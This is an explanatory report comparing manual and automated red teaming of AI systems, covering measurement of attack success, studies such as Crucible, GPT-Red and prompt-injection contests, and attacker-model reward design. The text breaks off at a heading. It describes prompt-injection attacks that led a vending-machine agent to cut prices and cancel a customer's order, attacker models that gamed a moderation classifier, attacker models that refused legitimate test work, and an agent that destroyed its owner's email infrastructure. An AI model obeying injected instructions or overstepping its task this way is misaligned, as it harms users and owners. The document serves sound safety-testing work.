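# Combining Manual and Automated Red Teaming of AI Systems: What Each Finds, and Where Human Judgement Is Needed

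## What are manual and automated red teaming, and what is coverage?

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully or wrongly, so that its developers learn of its faults before those faults hurt anyone. People devise the tests in manual red teaming, and software devises them in automated red teaming. The software is usually a second language model that writes test messages, scores the answers and tries again. The official US definition, in the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers both: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

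The name comes from military war games, in which a red team played the enemy to expose weak points in a plan. Cybersecurity later adopted the practice, using testers to simulate break-ins. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) trace this history and argue that because of it, testers still tend to picture a threat as a hostile person and pay less attention to harms to people who never tried to break anything. Two papers from 2022 shaped red teaming for language models. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic recruited 324 US crowdworkers and published 38,961 of their attacks. For *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind had one model write questions for another and used a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories,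 to pick out the offensive replies. They meant this to complement manual testing. The chatbots in both studies are long obsolete, but later work still builds on the methods.

People in the field disagree on how broad the term is. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that most people it spoke to at that year's DEF CON hacking conference used "AI red-teaming" to mean sending prompts (written inputs) to a language model. To a security specialist, it also means attacking the software around the model. The practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) also differed. Those at outsourcing firms described simulating attacks to find technical risks, while staff at technology companies described a more interpretive job, closer to assessing how the system responds to people. ISO/IEC (2025) lists a project to produce an international specification with agreed definitions,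 which was still under development in January 2026, according to SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026).

### Target, judge, threat model and success rate

Imagine an online shop that sells garden tools and kitchenware, with a chatbot that answers customers' questions about products, orders and returns. If someone tests the chatbot, the chatbot is the target. The person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a failure is the judge.

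A judge needs a criterion, for instance "the answer contradicts the shop's returns policy". *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the judge from the criterion, because the judge only approximates the criterion, often poorly. The criterion can also be bad. The paper gives the example of a rule that counts any answer containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure, which is precise but worthless as a measure of safety. Many researchers never state a criterion. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. Most of the others took their definition from earlier work or left it to the model doing the judging.

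A threat model lists the harms, attackers and settings that a test sets out to examine. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes each case by the system, the actor, the techniques the actor uses, the weakness those techniques exploit and the resulting impact. The actor may be a scammer or an ordinary user with no bad intent. The team, at Microsoft, starts from the impact and plans backwards, because this makes its findings more likely to be relevant to real risks. In the shop, a tester who starts from "a customer loses a refund" will write different tests from one who starts from a collection of known tricks.

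Attack success rate is the share of tries in which the target fails, so it depends on what counts as a try. If a tester asks the chatbot the same question about returns 50 times and gets one wrong answer, the rate is 2% when counted by attempts but 100% when counted by goals, because the tester achieved the single goal of getting a wrong answer to that question. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which is 98% when *p* is 1% and *K* is 392.

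The figure of 392 comes from Chouldechova and colleagues' critique of a published comparison of two attack methods on a Llama 2 model, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% figure in effect counted a prompt as a success if any of 392 answers to it was harmful, while the 31% figure used a single answer per prompt. The critics also sent each of 160 supposedly harmful prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high randomness setting, without any attack method. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the unit and the number of tries.

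### A manual exercise, from briefing to report

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI organises testing by outsiders. OpenAI's staff usually draw up the first list of priorities, because they know what the new model can do and where earlier models went wrong. The outside testers then refine or expand the list. A good entry on the list answers the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

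The organisers also decide which version of the system to test. Testing a model before its safeguards are added shows early what it can do, but the findings may be out of date once the safeguards are in place. The released product is the most realistic version to test, but by then the public is already using it.

The organisers then brief the testers on what the system does, which safeguards it has, which areas matter most and how to write up a result. For exploratory work, they may deliberately leave the instructions open. Testers probe the system and record each finding, typically as the exact prompt and answer, a category, a risk level on a fixed scale and a note on how they chose that level. At the end, the company sorts the findings into those that break an existing policy, those that do not, and those that no policy covers, where it has to decide whether it wants one. It can also use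 helpful prompts as starting points for automated tests of later models.

The threat model determines who should take part. Domain experts can assess answers that laypeople cannot. For example, scientists examined how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Security specialists look at the whole application. In one Microsoft operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to discover the system's internal functions, got the system to write a script that ran them, and extracted private user data.

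Crowd workers produce many varied attacks. Ganguli and colleagues asked workers to get an assistant to say harmful things in conversation. At each turn, workers picked the more harmful of two answers, and at the end they rated the attack from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. When three reviewers per conversation reread 1,000 of these attacks, they and the original workers often disagreed about which had succeeded. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 after the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

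People affected by the system may also take part, though less often than the literature recommends. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that users from marginalised groups may worry about being misgendered or about coded hate speech, concerns that formal test procedures rarely include. In *DAMAGeR*, a conference tutorial on combining manual and automated methods, Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini (2025) argue for wide recruitment on practical grounds, because people with different life experiences try different things.

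### The automated loop

Automated methods vary a good deal in their engineering, but most of them repeat four steps. In the shop the loop would run like this:

1. Propose a test. An attacker model, meaning a language model that writes tests, produces a batch of messages, say 200 questions about returns.
2. Score the answer. The chatbot replies to each message, and a judge scores how badly the reply contradicts the returns policy.
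3. Select the best. The software keeps the messages that drew the worst replies.
4. Revise. The attacker model writes new messages modelled on those, and the loop starts again.

Perez and colleagues first gave their attacker model only the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and let it continue the list until they had half a million questions. Of these, 18,444 (about 3.7%) drew an offensive reply. To select, they sampled from the questions with odds that rose steeply with the classifier's score. To revise, they put five of the sampled questions into the attacker's prompt as examples to imitate. In another version they used reinforcement learning, which changes the attacker model itself to earn higher scores, and the share of questions with offensive replies rose above 40%.

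The loop can also work on one attack at a time. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), the software runs an attack and stops if the judge marks it successful. Otherwise, the target's own session generates a criticism of the failed attempt. The software passes only that criticism to a separate attacker model, which uses it and the record of earlier attempts to write the next version. The software repeats these steps until it reaches the limit on attempts.

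The scoring step does not always need a language model. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a model to grade compliance with a policy, but a simple rule is enough to detect whether the target refused a request. When a model does the scoring, it is also unclear how far to trust the scores. Whichever scorer the loop uses, a person has to specify what it should look for. CSET makes this point about the popular software frameworks, which automate tedious repetition but cannot determine which failures are worth finding.

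### Issues, examples and attacks

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) distinguishes three things red teaming can find. An issue is a type of bad behaviour, such as hate speech. An example is an instance of it, such as a joke that demeans one nationality. An attack is the input that gets the system to produce the example, such as a request to play a bigoted character in a story.

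Coverage, the share of possible failures that a set of tests has examined, means something different at each level.

| Level | In the shopping assistant | What coverage means here | What else there is to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Misleading customers about their rights | Harms covered | Revealing another customer's order; giving some customers worse service |
| Example | Saying that a faulty kettle cannot go back | Situations covered | Gifts, sale items, late deliveries, customers writing in a second language |
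| Attack | Stating a false policy and asking the chatbot to confirm it | Attack methods covered | A plain question, role play, instructions hidden in a product review |

Good coverage at one level is little evidence of good coverage at the others. A tester who finds forty ways to make the chatbot misstate the rule on kettles has covered attack methods well but has hardly tested the rest of the shop's business. Another tester who asks one plain question about every product and every kind of return covers many situations, but doesn't test how the chatbot responds when a customer pressures it.

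The early studies had gaps of both kinds. In the reinforcement-learning run with the highest failure rate, 78% of the questions that Perez and colleagues' attacker model wrote contained the word "invisible", because the model kept repeating a successful question about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Some crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' study also reused a template, which asked for an insulting term for some group beginning with some letter, and changed only the group and the letter. The crowdworkers missed a type of harm as well, since none of them asked for malicious computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code.

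Some automated systems now treat the levels separately. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first have a language model list many specific goals, each with its own test of success. Instructions for hijacking a car and advice on laundering money are separate goals, since a model that refuses one may still supply the other. The researchers then train an attacker model to reach those goals, with an extra reward for tactics unlike those it has already tried. The goals widen the range of examples and the extra reward widens the range of attacks, but neither shows whether the original list of issues was the right one. Ganguli and colleagues call the space of possible harms unknown and unbounded, so coverage can only be measured against a list that somebody drew up.

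### Why a failure in a test is not yet a harm

In this report, impact validation means using human judgement to check whether a test finding corresponds to unfairness or harm for real people. The term is not settled in the field. The check is necessary because a failure is only an answer that a judge has marked as bad, and such an answer may hurt nobody, for several reasons.

A prompt labelled "harmful" may be innocent. One set of such prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues inspected included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They also judged ten prompts in the set's category for political activities against OpenAI's policy. Answering would clearly break the policy for one prompt and clearly would not for two, and the other seven were borderline.

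The system may also do what the tester asked without causing harm. Wan and colleagues make this distinction and give the example of a model that, when asked for fake news, wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. A judge that only looks for refusals counts this as a successful attack. Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attacks that sought personal information. Some of the addresses the assistant gave appeared to be invented. The researchers could not easily check items such as social security numbers, and removed them from the published data to be safe.

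The setting also matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model's mistakes are far more dangerous when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing.

Harm can also occur when no test has failed. If the shop's chatbot answers every question correctly but gives fuller help to customers who write in polished English, a judge who reads one answer at a time will pass them all. The unfairness is visible only when someone compares the answers given to different customers. In the kettle example, the person validating the chatbot would want to know whether customers act on what it tells them, whether the returns page corrects it, and whether staff pay the refund anyway.

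## Do people or automated tools break more systems in direct comparisons?

Published comparisons have produced conflicting results. Automated attackers did better in a large study of hacking puzzles in early 2025, people did better in a contest later that year, and in July 2026 OpenAI reported that an attacker model it had trained beat people by a wide margin. The balance has probably moved towards automation, at least for the kinds of attack these studies tested. It is hard to tell by how much, because none of the comparisons gave both sides the same time, number of tries and scoring rules.

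### The Crucible study

Much of the evidence for automation comes from Crucible, the security company Dreadnode's free online platform for hacking puzzles. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days, from February 2024 to March 2025. In a typical challenge, the player tries to get a language model to reveal a secret string that the model has instructions to protect. Software checks the string, so nobody has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Players can type messages into a chat window or write a program that sends them, and Dreadnode supplies sample code for such programs.

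Mulla and colleagues mainly counted user-challenge pairs. A pair covers everything one user tried on one challenge, and it counts as a success if the user eventually solved the challenge. Users succeeded in 47.6% of the pairs in which they did everything by hand, and in 69.5% of the 347 pairs in which they used any automation. Within those 347, the success rate was 76.9% for the 160 pairs that used automation alone and 63.1% for the 187 that mixed automated and manual sessions.

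Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although on some of them only a handful of people automated. The difference doesn't come from people automating the easier challenges, because reweighting the manual success rates to match the challenges they automated gives roughly 48%, almost the same as the overall manual rate. Programs also keep going when people would stop. In one automated session the first success came on the 614th message, and Mulla and colleagues think a person would have abandoned that approach after a few dozen.

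The main problem is that users chose their own method. Only about 5% of pairs involved automation, and the people who wrote programs to attack a chatbot probably knew more about the subject and were more determined than the average player. They might have done better than average by hand too.

Some users may have turned to automation only after failing by hand. This would bias the comparison against automation, because they would be automating the challenges they found hardest. It would also fit the lower success rate of the mixed pairs. On the other hand, a mixed pair counts as automated even if the user typed the winning message.

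Mulla and colleagues also had to infer from the logs which sessions were automated. They labelled a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had 10 or fewer. For less obvious sessions, they trained a classifier that relied most heavily on the number of requests. Two language models then read the sessions it flagged, and one labelled 580 as automated while the other labelled 881. The labels therefore partly measure persistence. A program that solved a challenge in five requests would probably count as manual, and Mulla and colleagues accept that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

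A session with more attempts is more likely to succeed. The paper reports an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The first figure cannot hold for all 868 sessions labelled automated, since they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole study. The study's totals allow about 70 per automated session, which is still far more than 8. If every attempt had a 2% chance of success, 8 attempts would produce at least one success about 15% of the time, and 70 attempts about 76% of the time. Real attempts are not independent and the challenges differ in difficulty, but the number of attempts alone could produce a gap as large as the one in the study.

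Dreadnode employees wrote the paper, and the company sells automated testing, so a replication by people with no stake in the result would be valuable. The targets were also weak, since most challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral, which were far behind the best models even then.

The figures on speed are less reliable than those on success. Mulla and colleagues report that successful manual attempts were about 5.2 times faster than automated ones, but their medians of 1.5 and 11.6 minutes give a ratio of nearly 8. They also report that automation was twice as fast on one challenge, at 82 minutes against 167, although their table of results contains no purely manual solution to it. They acknowledge a selection effect, since people rarely write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes. The quick manual solutions come largely from easy puzzles, so they don't show that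 people are faster at the same task.

The study is most useful for showing how much the result depends on what counts as one try.

| What counts as one try | All users | No automation | Any automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 1.97% | – | – |
| One user's whole effort on one challenge | 48.79% | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| One challenge, pooling everyone's efforts | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

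Users eventually solved almost half of the challenges they tried, so the models were less secure than the first row alone might suggest. The rate per message in that row also depends on which challenges people spent their time on. One very hard challenge received 55,201 attempts, about a quarter of the total, and almost all failed. Without it, the rate would be about 2.6%. In the last row, automation's lead shrinks to one challenge, because with enough people trying, somebody solves nearly every challenge by either method.

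Dreadnode has since used Crucible's challenges to test AI agents, which are language models that can take actions as well as write text. In *AIRTBench* (2025), each agent starts with the same information as a human player, and its score is the share of challenges it solves. The agents cannot choose which challenges to attempt, so choice does not skew their scores, but it could still skew the human results because the players could choose.

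### Twenty-nine shared scenarios

People did better in the second comparison. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried to break 12 published defences for language models, most of which had stopped nearly all attacks in their developers' own tests. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used both automated attacks and an online contest with more than 500 participants. The automated attacks and the contest had 29 scenarios in common.

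All 29 scenarios involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Each scenario paired a model, sometimes protected by a defence, with an ordinary task and a harmful action the attacker wanted. The automated attacker was a search program that ran the loop described in the previous section and could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

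At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 20 (69%). People as a group also needed fewer queries to succeed. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

The group's result is less decisive than it sounds because it compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Nasr and colleagues gave people credit for a scenario if any participant broke it. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time.

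The search was run only once per scenario, though its results can vary a lot between runs. If runs were independent and each succeeded in 69% of scenarios, three runs would succeed in 97%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because if one run fails on a scenario, the next is likely to fail too. Nasr and colleagues still expect several runs to help significantly. A longer run would probably add less, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

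The contest put people at a disadvantage too. They did not know that some of the models had defences, whereas the search received a detector's confidence score as feedback when it attacked a model with a filter. The prizes also rewarded short attacks. A participant who had already broken a scenario could earn more by shortening the successful message, which used up attempts without breaking anything new.

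The comparison with individuals is fairer, but it covers only three people, who did not spend the same effort on every scenario. It suggests that in autumn 2025 a single run of a good search program did about as well as a strong human attacker. As a group, people broke nine scenarios that the search did not, which supports Nasr and colleagues' point that testers could not yet rely on automation alone.

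### Stronger attacker models in 2026

The search program was a fairly simple procedure built around an ordinary language model. In 2026 OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to attack. It learned by attacking a varied group of other models that were learning to resist at the same time, so it had to find better attacks as they improved (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent commercial models.

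OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025, rebuilding the test environment internally. The target was GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model not trained as an attacker. When it had to write a single attack without trying it on the target first, it did about as well as the human attackers on average. It did clearly better once it could test its attacks on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. The change since 2025 therefore comes partly from general-purpose models becoming good attackers and partly from training models for the job, which adds a lot more.

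After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancelling another customer's order. No human attacker took part, so the test does not compare GPT-Red with people.

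The gap between 84% and 13% probably overstates the difference between GPT-Red and a determined human expert. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest that produced the human attacks. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, an average of about 500 for each combination of model and scenario. Participants could switch at any time, so some combinations received much more attention than others. They also did not know which model they were attacking, whereas GPT-Red had trained against a series of OpenAI's own earlier models.

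The scoring matters here as well, because these success rates are not interchangeable. The announcement describes the figures as shares of scenarios, while the paper describes them as average attack success rates. If the 13% is an average over attacks that people wrote, it reflects a much harsher standard than that of Nasr and colleagues, who required only one success among hundreds of participants. On the contest's own measure, successes divided by attempts, Dziemian and colleagues found rates between 0.5% and 8.5%, depending on the model.

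Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it missed. The test could not detect this advantage because its scenarios and goals were fixed in advance. GPT-Red also had less training on images, multi-turn attacks, and getting models to produce forbidden content. The result is therefore strong evidence about prompt injection, but much weaker for other kinds of red teaming.

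In a smaller trial from September 2026, the results for people and automated tools were closer. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence against prompt injection, but also reports how well attacks worked without it. The researchers hired seven experienced red teamers, who spent 144 hours attacking four models on simulated banking tasks. Two automated attackers worked on an overlapping set of tasks. The table gives the share of tasks in which at least one attack worked.

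| Target, without the new defence | People's attacks | People's and automated attacks together |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Zhang and colleagues caution that the two columns are not directly comparable because the human figures cover 42 tasks and the combined figures cover 45. But the combined percentages for these four models work out to whole numbers of tasks only if the total is 42. If it is 42, automation raised the number of broken tasks on GPT-5.4 mini from 20 to 35.

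Automation added nothing on the other three models, but it had limited opportunity to do so. People had already broken 41 of the 42 tasks on Claude Haiku 4.5, so automation could have added at most one. The automated attackers never worked directly on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers only replayed attacks that had worked elsewhere, while the human experts could adapt to each model's responses. GPT-5.4 mini was the only model that the automated attackers worked on directly and that still left them room to improve on the experts, and they broke many tasks there that the experts had not. The combined figures do not show how many tasks automation would have broken without the experts.

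Some of the highest figures for automation come with no human comparison. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), Dreadnode describes an agent that plans and runs attacks from a plain-language request. With one human operator, it carried out 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, and 85% succeeded. The target was easy, though, since the agent's attack methods succeeded 80% of the time even without the optional step of translating, encoding or reframing the request.

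Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that a single model served as both attacker and judge, and that nobody had formally compared the agent with expert humans. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of the agent's developers, told the outlet that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, at social engineering that depends heavily on context, and on systems few people have attacked before. This is his opinion, but it runs against his commercial interest.

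### Cost, skill and the number of attempts

A fair comparison would give people and programs the same budget, but it is not obvious how to measure that budget. Allowing the same number of attempts favours people, who think before each message, while a program can easily send hundreds of poor ones. Allowing the same amount of time favours programs because they attack much faster. Dreadnode's agent ran about 225 attacks an hour, whereas the seven experts in Zhang and colleagues' study together submitted about 20 for each hour of work.

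The published figures don't allow a proper comparison of cost. Zhang and colleagues paid about $20,000 for their experts' work, or roughly $52 for each attack that succeeded against at least one model. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe had $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, which is less than $5 each. The contest figure leaves out the cost of running the platform and the models, and the unpaid time of everyone who won nothing. The two projects also attacked different targets.

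The cost of automation depends on whether training is counted. Once GPT-Red has been trained, another thousand attacks may cost very little, but few organisations could afford to train such a model. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, so most companies choosing between a human team and an automated tool today cannot use it. The GPT-5.5 result is more relevant to their choice than the 84% because it came from a general-purpose model, although the test gave that model convenient access to the target.

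Skill is at least as hard to equalise. On Crucible, 41.1% of users never solved a challenge, and the median user made 18 attempts. Nasr and colleagues point out that most submissions in an open contest may come from beginners, or from people who repeatedly resubmit the same thing, possibly with a program. The outcome therefore depends on whether the tool is compared with the average participant, which favours the tool, or with the best result from several hundred people, which favours the people.

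Which comparison is more useful depends on the decision. A company that can afford one tester for a week needs to know how the tool compares with one competent person. A company about to release a product to millions of users should care more about what the whole crowd can find, since many people will soon be trying to break the product.

Success rates per attempt are especially unreliable in open contests. In one task in Nasr and colleagues' contest, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded when it had no defence, and 23.8% succeeded when the organisers put a filter in front of it. Different people may have attempted the two versions, or participants who had found a working attack may have kept submitting shorter variants of it. Either explanation is more plausible than the filter making the model easier to attack. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that differences in counting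 can distort a comparison between two automated methods. The problem is worse with people because they decide when to stop.

AI developers have access to the strongest automated attackers but still pay for human ones. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored a prompt-injection contest that opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of Reflection's model Beam with both an automated attacker and scenarios from the recurring public contest. OpenAI also plans to keep using human and third-party red teamers alongside GPT-Red. Sponsorship has publicity value, so it is imperfect evidence of what human attackers add, but these companies would have little reason to spend so much on attacks that their own software already finds.

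However, human testers may become harder to recruit. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than tricking a chatbot did in 2024, when the best performer on the company's platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work.

The target models are also changing. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and in the rebuilt contest GPT-Red's success rate against the new model fell below 4%. None of the human attacks from the 2025 contest work on it. But people wrote those attacks for older models, so their failure is weak evidence of how a skilled person would do against GPT-5.6 with time to study it. A new comparison would need new attempts by both people and automated tools.

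## Why do people and automated tools find different failures?

An automated tool makes thousands of attempts at an objective that somebody set in advance, while a person makes far fewer attempts but can change the objective partway through. This explains much of the difference in what they find. In the comparisons above, each broke some targets that the other did not.

### Cheap attempts at a fixed objective

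The ability of automated tools to make many attempts matters most when a failure is rare. If a shop's chatbot misstates the returns policy once in 500 tries, a tester who asks 20 times will probably miss it, while a program that asks 5,000 times will trigger it about ten times.

The drawback comes from the fixed objective. Beutel and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning tends to make an attacker model repeat nearly the same successful attack. Once an attack earns close to the full reward, a new idea will usually score the same or worse, so the training doesn't encourage the model to try one. Asking a model for attacks without training it produces widely varied attacks, but they almost never work. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that failed.

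### Rewarding variety

Beutel and colleagues addressed this by making variety part of the attacker model's reward. They generated the specific goals described earlier either by giving a language model a couple of examples and asking for 200 more, or by converting an existing collection of human-written attacks. For instance, they turned a message asking how to embezzle money into the goal "explain how to embezzle money", with a matching yes-or-no test for the answer.

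The attacker model then earned a reward for reaching its assigned goal. A second model applied the yes-or-no test to the target's answer. In the experiments on unsafe content, half of the success reward came from this test and half from a general moderation classifier's score.

Specific goals did not stop the attacker from reusing a format. It would ask for a satirical opinion piece about running over protesters, then for a satirical opinion piece about something else. So the researchers had it write several attacks in a row for the same goal and rewarded each new one for being unlike the earlier ones:

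difference reward = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attack)

Software measures similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtracted the part that reflected the goal, so the comparison covered mainly style and tactics. They also penalised long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise look original by adding arbitrary text.

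They multiplied the rewards together, so a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another. Suppose an attack on the shop's chatbot has a success score of 0.95 but a similarity of 0.9 to an earlier one. Leaving the length penalty aside, it earns 0.95 × (1 − 0.9), or about 0.1. A new tactic with a success score of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.4 earns 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 0.3. The attacker therefore earns more by trying the new tactic, even though it works less well.

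The table shows the results against GPT-4 Turbo, which is now long out of date. The success rate is the share of attacks that drew an answer the moderation classifier flagged. A diversity of zero would mean that all the attacks were essentially the same.

| Attacker model | Success rate per attack | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no attack training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
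| Trained on the moderation score alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained on specific goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Trained on specific goals and differences in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The last version's attacks succeeded somewhat less often but were much more varied, although results differed a good deal between training runs. But the attacks often didn't match the goals the attacker was given. When the researchers counted only attacks that achieved the specific goal, the success rate was 15% for the version trained on goals alone and 3% for the versions also rewarded for producing different attacks. The attacker had mostly learned to produce whatever the moderation classifier would flag. Diversity scores could also be misleading. An earlier method that penalised repetition scored fairly well, but its attacks looked much alike to a human reader.

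A newer method gets its variety from material that people have written. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics that an earlier project gathered from the internet. In each round, the software draws 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic, and a small neural network estimates how likely each is to work. The attacker model writes an attack from the most promising one, a judge scores the target's answer, and the network learns from the score. The software does not reuse successful combinations.

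The researchers, from the bank Capital One, compared this with choosing combinations at random. They tried a cautious setting, which explores more, and an aggressive one, which concentrates on what has worked. Each ran for 10,000 attacks on Llama 3 70B.

| | Random | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different harmful requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
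| Average similarity between successful attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

The cautious setting produced more successes and more distinct requests than random choice, so more success does not always mean less variety. The aggressive setting produced almost three times as many successes as the cautious one, but it used each successful request about four times. A team that reported only the 4,500 successes would mislead readers about how much it had learned.

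More than 8 trillion combinations are possible when each attack uses two tactics. But they all draw on requests and tactics that were already documented, and one of the method's stated purposes is to search documented areas thoroughly. Zymet and colleagues see value in other systems that learn tactics from scratch, though they note that one such system found only a few dozen new tactics over many trials.

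An automated search can also be made to cover every chosen category of failure. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, required their search to find failures in each of six categories, including data leaks and misuse of tools. It found 47 failures in an open-weight model, compared with 12 found by manual experts using the same number of queries. When the researchers removed the requirement, the search left some categories unexplored. The 47 failures included 12 attack patterns that the researchers classed as novel, but all of them fell within the original six categories because the search could not add new ones.

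### Harms that an attacker model refuses to test

Most commercial language models have had safety training, which may make them refuse to do red teaming. Beutel and colleagues therefore built their attacker from a model without safety guardrails.

Newer agents have the same problem. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that Dreadnode's red-teaming agent sometimes refuses to set up a legitimate test because the underlying model treats the request as harmful. Models with strong safety training do this for sensitive subjects such as self-harm and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Dreadnode team therefore used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for its study of Llama Scout. In May 2026 the team was still working on full evaluations for those weapons and for child safety.

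These gaps are likely to include some of the most serious harms, and a success rate can hide them. Suppose a company plans 50 tests about self-harm, the attacker model refuses to write 40 of them, and the target handles the other ten well. The report will show no failures, although the tool skipped most of the planned tests. Reporting the attacker's refusals alongside the target's failures would reveal the gap.

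A developer can generate attacks with an internal model that has had no safety training. Outside testers usually have to find a model that won't refuse to write attacks, and it may be a weaker attacker than one that refused.

### What people notice and what they miss

A person can recognise a fault that no criterion describes. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a case in which an AI agent destroyed its owner's email infrastructure while protecting a secret for someone else. An automated judge that checked only whether the agent had revealed the secret would have passed the agent. A person reading the whole record would notice the damage, even if no criterion mentioned email.

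People also have local knowledge that is hard to write into a test. A customer of the garden shop might complain in local slang, mix two languages in one sentence or use a polite euphemism for a threat. Someone from the same place will notice when the chatbot misreads such a message. OpenAI chooses testers partly for their knowledge of regional politics and languages, and lists cultural nuance among the real-world factors it wants to understand.

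However, Wei and colleagues describe manual testing as expensive, hard to reproduce and limited to a small part of what someone could ask. Most people also make too few attempts to find many rare failures.

Testers also respond to incentives, as the prizes for shorter attacks in Nasr and colleagues' contest showed. A company that paid testers for each successful attack would probably get many variants of the easiest one. Beutel and colleagues saw similar repetition in their attacker models, for a similar reason.

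People return to familiar themes even without such a reward. Some of the crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' study, for example, reused a template for insults. More workers from the same pool would have produced more attacks, but perhaps not many new kinds.

People may also be finding it harder to recognize failures in technical fields. OpenAI warned in 2024 that as models became more capable, testers would need more knowledge to judge whether an answer was dangerous.

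### The threat-model coverage gap

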